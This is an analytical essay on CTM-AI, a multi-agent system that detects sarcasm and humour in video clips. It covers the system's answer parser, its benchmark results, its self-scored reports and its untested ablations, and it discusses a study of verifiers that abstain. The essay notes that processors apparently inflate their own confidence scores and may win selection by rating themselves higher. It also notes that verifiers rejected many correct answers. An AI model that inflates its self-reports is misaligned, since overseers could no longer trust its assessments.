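The parser removes any uncertainty left in the final report. For humour, it may answer "Yes" only if the report identifies a specific technique, such as wordplay, with a confidence of at least 0.6 and concrete evidence. If the report calls humour "possible" or "ambiguous" without strong evidence, it should answer "No". The output is therefore "No" both when the report rules out a joke and when it is inconclusive.

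The benchmark requires a yes or no, so the parser has to convert the selected report into one or the other. Yu and colleagues added the detailed rules for humour because they found models can lean towards one answer. Two of the rules would help with the clip from the talk. Audience laughter counts as strong evidence for "Yes", and a calm delivery doesn't count against a joke. But the parser can apply the first rule only if the report mentions the laughter. Keeping "can't tell" as a third output would be better for a real user.

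The parser may help explain CTM-AI's worst result. With Qwen3-Omni-Flash in place of Gemini, CTM-AI raised accuracy on the sarcasm clips from 54.8% to 66.8%, but lowered it on UR-FUNNY from 70.2% to 66.6%. Yu and colleagues suspect a bias towards one label. *MultiBench* (2021) reports that half the clips in UR-FUNNY are humorous. With that split, the published scores are consistent with a drop in "Yes" answers from about 64% to 37%.

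However, the parser's rules can't be the whole cause. CTM-AI with Gemini used the same parser, and its scores fit an almost even split between "Yes" and "No". Qwen's processors may have produced more uncertain reports, which the parser turned into "No", or more reports that were already negative. Counting the uncertain reports before parsing would help distinguish these explanations.

### A component that may decline to answer

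Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a system in which one model instance, the reasoner, proposed an answer and another, the verifier, could approve it or replace it with "I don't know" for lack of evidence. They used 2,079 questions about images and documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture or changing the question.

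GPT-5 alone declined 4.9% of the unanswerable exam-style questions. With a verifier, it declined 61.7%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 53.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a verifier raised the share declined from 1.2% to 82.9% and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 38.2%. A verifier can therefore make a system abstain more often, but these verifiers also rejected many good answers.

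Allowing up to three rounds of revision didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions recovered to 59.1%, but the model declined only 45.8% of the unanswerable ones. When a prompt spelled out the consequences of wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 41.7% of unanswerable questions without a verifier, up from 1.2%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one point.

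The kind of gap also mattered. In a more detailed test on the same exam-style questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 78.5% of those that asked for something impossible, but only 26.2% of those with masked or cropped pictures. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when the problem is explicit and try to recover an answer when some evidence remains. Sharp frames that show slides but no face are probably among the harder cases, like the masked and cropped pictures.

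### Results against one model, voting and debate

The main tests used 356 clips from MUStARD, a collection of TV scenes labelled for sarcasm, and 992 from UR-FUNNY. The table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No") and the average number of model calls per clip. Every system used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The "layers of agents" row reports results for the chain that ends in an aggregator model.

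| System | Sarcasm, F1 | Calls | Humour, F1 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all channels | 71.7 | 1.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.3 | 3.0 | 58.7 | 3.0 |
| Debate with a judge | 63.8 | 10.0 | 66.1 | 10.0 |
| Layers of agents | 72.0 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 10.2 |
| CTM-AI, up to two rounds | 69.8 | 6.9 | 70.0 | 9.4 |
| CTM-AI, up to three rounds | 72.2 | 9.7 | 72.1 | 17.0 |

CTM-AI clearly beat voting and debate on humour. Some of that lead may come from the parser's rules about laughter and calm delivery, because the majority vote, as described, counts the processors' answers without using the parser.

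CTM-AI's advantage over a single model is much less certain. With up to three rounds, its accuracy was 0.4 points higher than the single model's on sarcasm, a difference of about one clip, and 1.4 points higher on humour, roughly the size of the sampling error for 992 clips. With up to two rounds, it scored below the single model on both tests. It also took 42.8 seconds per humour clip, compared with 8.8 for the single model.

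Separate processors probably help most when no single model can handle all the channels, or when a developer needs to inspect the reports. In the UR-FUNNY failure, the repeated question clearly showed what was missing. A single model might have given the same wrong answer without showing this.

### Do the scores select the right report?

Because the processors score their own reports, Yu and colleagues tested whether the scores were useful. Selecting the report with the lowest score reduced F1 on sarcasm by 9.3 points, and selecting one at random also hurt performance, so the scores carry some information.

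The lowest-score test may exaggerate how well the scores track correctness, because reports without a clear verdict should score lowest and the parser turns them into "No". Part of the drop could come from picking these reports rather than wrong ones. A stricter test would include only reports with a clear verdict and check whether the correct ones score higher.

The scores also look inflated. Under the prompt's scoring guidance, most answers should get 0.4 to 0.7 for relevance and confidence, but on the sarcasm clips the averages were 0.78 for relevance and 0.71 for confidence in the first round, and 0.81 and 0.73 in the second. Yu and colleagues interpret the rise as processors refining their answers. Confidence scores could also rise just because the processors' input includes a confident report from the previous round, so the rise alone isn't evidence of better calibration.

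The team describe relevance and confidence scores as ranging from 0.6 to 1.0. The best possible report in that range scores 2.2 and the worst 1.2, so at a temperature of 1 the best is e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. If selecting by score matters as much as the tests suggest, the system probably used a lower temperature or always chose the highest-scoring report.

### A stronger processor that seldom won

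Replacing the text processor with OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, raised F1 on sarcasm from 72.2 to 78.1, well above o3's score on its own. Yet the system selected the text processor only 22.5% of the time, less than the one-third expected by chance. It selected audio 52.2% of the time and video 25.3%.

Yu and colleagues credit o3's questions and better-calibrated scores. The smaller model asked about "the typical comedic tone", while o3 asked, "Does Chandler roll his eyes?" A specific question gives the video processor something to look for, but if Chandler is off screen, it has the same weakness as the question about the missing face.

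When the text report won, the answer was right 82.5% of the time. This suggests that o3's scores were a reasonable guide to its own accuracy, but it is little evidence that they were comparable with the audio and video scores. A model that follows the strict scoring instructions will often lose to a weaker model that gives itself higher scores. The audio processor may have won so often because it had better evidence about sarcasm, or only because it rated itself higher. Testing each processor on clips it can judge correctly and clips it can't would help distinguish between these explanations.

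### A threshold that no score can exceed

The highest possible score is 1 + 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. The algorithm stops early only if a score is above the threshold, which was also 2.2 in the tests that varied the number of rounds. Even a perfect report can't stop the process in those tests, so every clip should run for the maximum number of rounds.

The call counts in the main results don't fit this. By the paper's formula, a round with three processors takes at least six calls, so three rounds should take at least 18. The reported averages were 9.7 for sarcasm and 17.0 for humour. Even if the last round skipped the broadcast and links, the minimum would be 15. Many sarcasm clips therefore seem to have stopped early, perhaps because the main tests used a lower threshold or the software doesn't follow the published rule.

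Yu and colleagues found that raising the threshold generally improved accuracy. A higher threshold also means more rounds, so the improvement may have come from the extra rounds rather than from holding the final report to a higher standard. Going from one round to four raised F1 from 65.0 to 73.8 on sarcasm and from 65.5 to 72.5 on humour.

### The rule that nobody removed

Yu and colleagues switched off four parts of CTM-AI in turn and measured the effect on sarcasm detection. F1 fell by 6.7 points without repeated rounds, 5.6 without the competition, 3.9 without links and 3.5 without the broadcast. They did not test removing the own-modality rule, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

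Testing the rule would require at least two kinds of clips, each run with and without the rule. In one kind, the first broadcast would contain a confident but false report, and another channel would contain clear evidence against it. The rule should help on these clips if the processors follow it. In the other kind, one channel would lack the deciding fact and another would contain it. If the rule makes the processor without the fact invent evidence or stick to a guess, accuracy on these clips should be lower with the rule than without it.
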